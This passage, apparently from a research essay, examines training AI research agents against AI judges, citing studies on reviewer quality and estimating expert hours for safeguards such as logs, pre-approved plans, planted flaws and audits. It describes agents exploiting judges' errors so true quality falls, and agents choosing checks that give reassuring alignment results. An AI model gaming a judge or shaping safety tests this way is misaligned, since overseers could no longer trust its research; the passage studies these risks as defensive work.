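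These checks are becoming routine. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results.

In mathematics, a proof checker can establish that a theorem is correct, but people still have to judge whether it matters. An agent rewarded for every checked proof could produce thousands of true statements that nobody wants. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, favor a large effort to formalize mathematics but oppose doing it as fast as possible, because they think a poor job could cause lasting damage.

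### Will stronger models be good enough judges?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, so rapid progress on them may be weak evidence of progress in the rest of research. As evidence, they cite the two agent-written papers that experts rejected in the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, and plan to repeat such tests with newer models.

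The opposing view is that stronger models will become good enough judges for training to work on open-ended research too. Recognizing good work is often easier than producing it, and a judge doesn't have to be perfect to improve an agent. The best evidence for this view comes from a study by Kim and colleagues, in which scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms above those of the top-rated human reviewers. Models have also improved very quickly at tasks that once looked too hard for them.

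But the same scientists' ratings became a benchmark for AI reviewers, and the best of three newer models scored only 50.5% on it. The agent will also improve along with the judge. Ordinary tests of reviewers don't measure the ability that matters here, which is catching the errors that remain after the agent has trained against the judge on thousands of papers. Gao and colleagues found that true quality still fell eventually with larger judges, but it improved more first, which gives the optimists some support.

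A developer could help settle this by training the same agent against several generations of judges and having experts audit the papers at regular intervals. If the experts' ratings kept rising for longer with each new judge, the optimists would have a strong case.

### Alignment research and expert time

For alignment research, running the code and keeping the logs are the easiest safeguards to justify. They can show that an agent tested a model for dishonesty and reported every run, and they take almost no expert time. Approving plans in advance is also promising, because the agent has to commit to which behaviors it will look for before it knows which choice gives the most reassuring answer.

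Delayed rewards are much weaker here, since the decisive test may come only when a dangerous system is deployed. One partial substitute is to hide a known flaw in a model and reward the agent for finding it. That gives a quick and definite answer, but real flaws may not resemble the planted ones.

The estimates below are for a training run of 10,000 papers, in 1,250 groups of eight that share a research question.

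| Safeguard | Expert hours | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Approve one plan for each group | About 210 | 10 minutes a plan |
| Audit 200 papers to measure the judge's errors | 320 to 1,140 | 1.6 to 5.7 hours a paper |
| Audit one paper in each group | 2,000 to 7,100 | 1.6 to 5.7 hours a paper |

The lower audit figure is the time unaided reviewers took per paper in Yue and colleagues' study, and the higher one is the time spent rating each paper in Kim and colleagues' study. Both are rough guides, since neither group was auditing alignment research. The first two safeguards together would take one specialist about four to nine months of full-time work, and the third could take several years.

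Software could reduce the time experts spend reviewing. Student reviewers found 9.4 problems per paper in 25 minutes with FactReview's report, and 5.6 in 96 minutes without it. However, the reference list of problems was drafted partly from FactReview's own output. Experts who rely on such a report may also miss what it misses.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents reviewed 72 student research projects. They reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context, which are likely to matter in alignment. Experts should therefore spend most of their audit time on whether an experiment on a test model supports a claim about the system to be deployed. Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgment to be unreliable on some of these questions too, so more auditing may not help.
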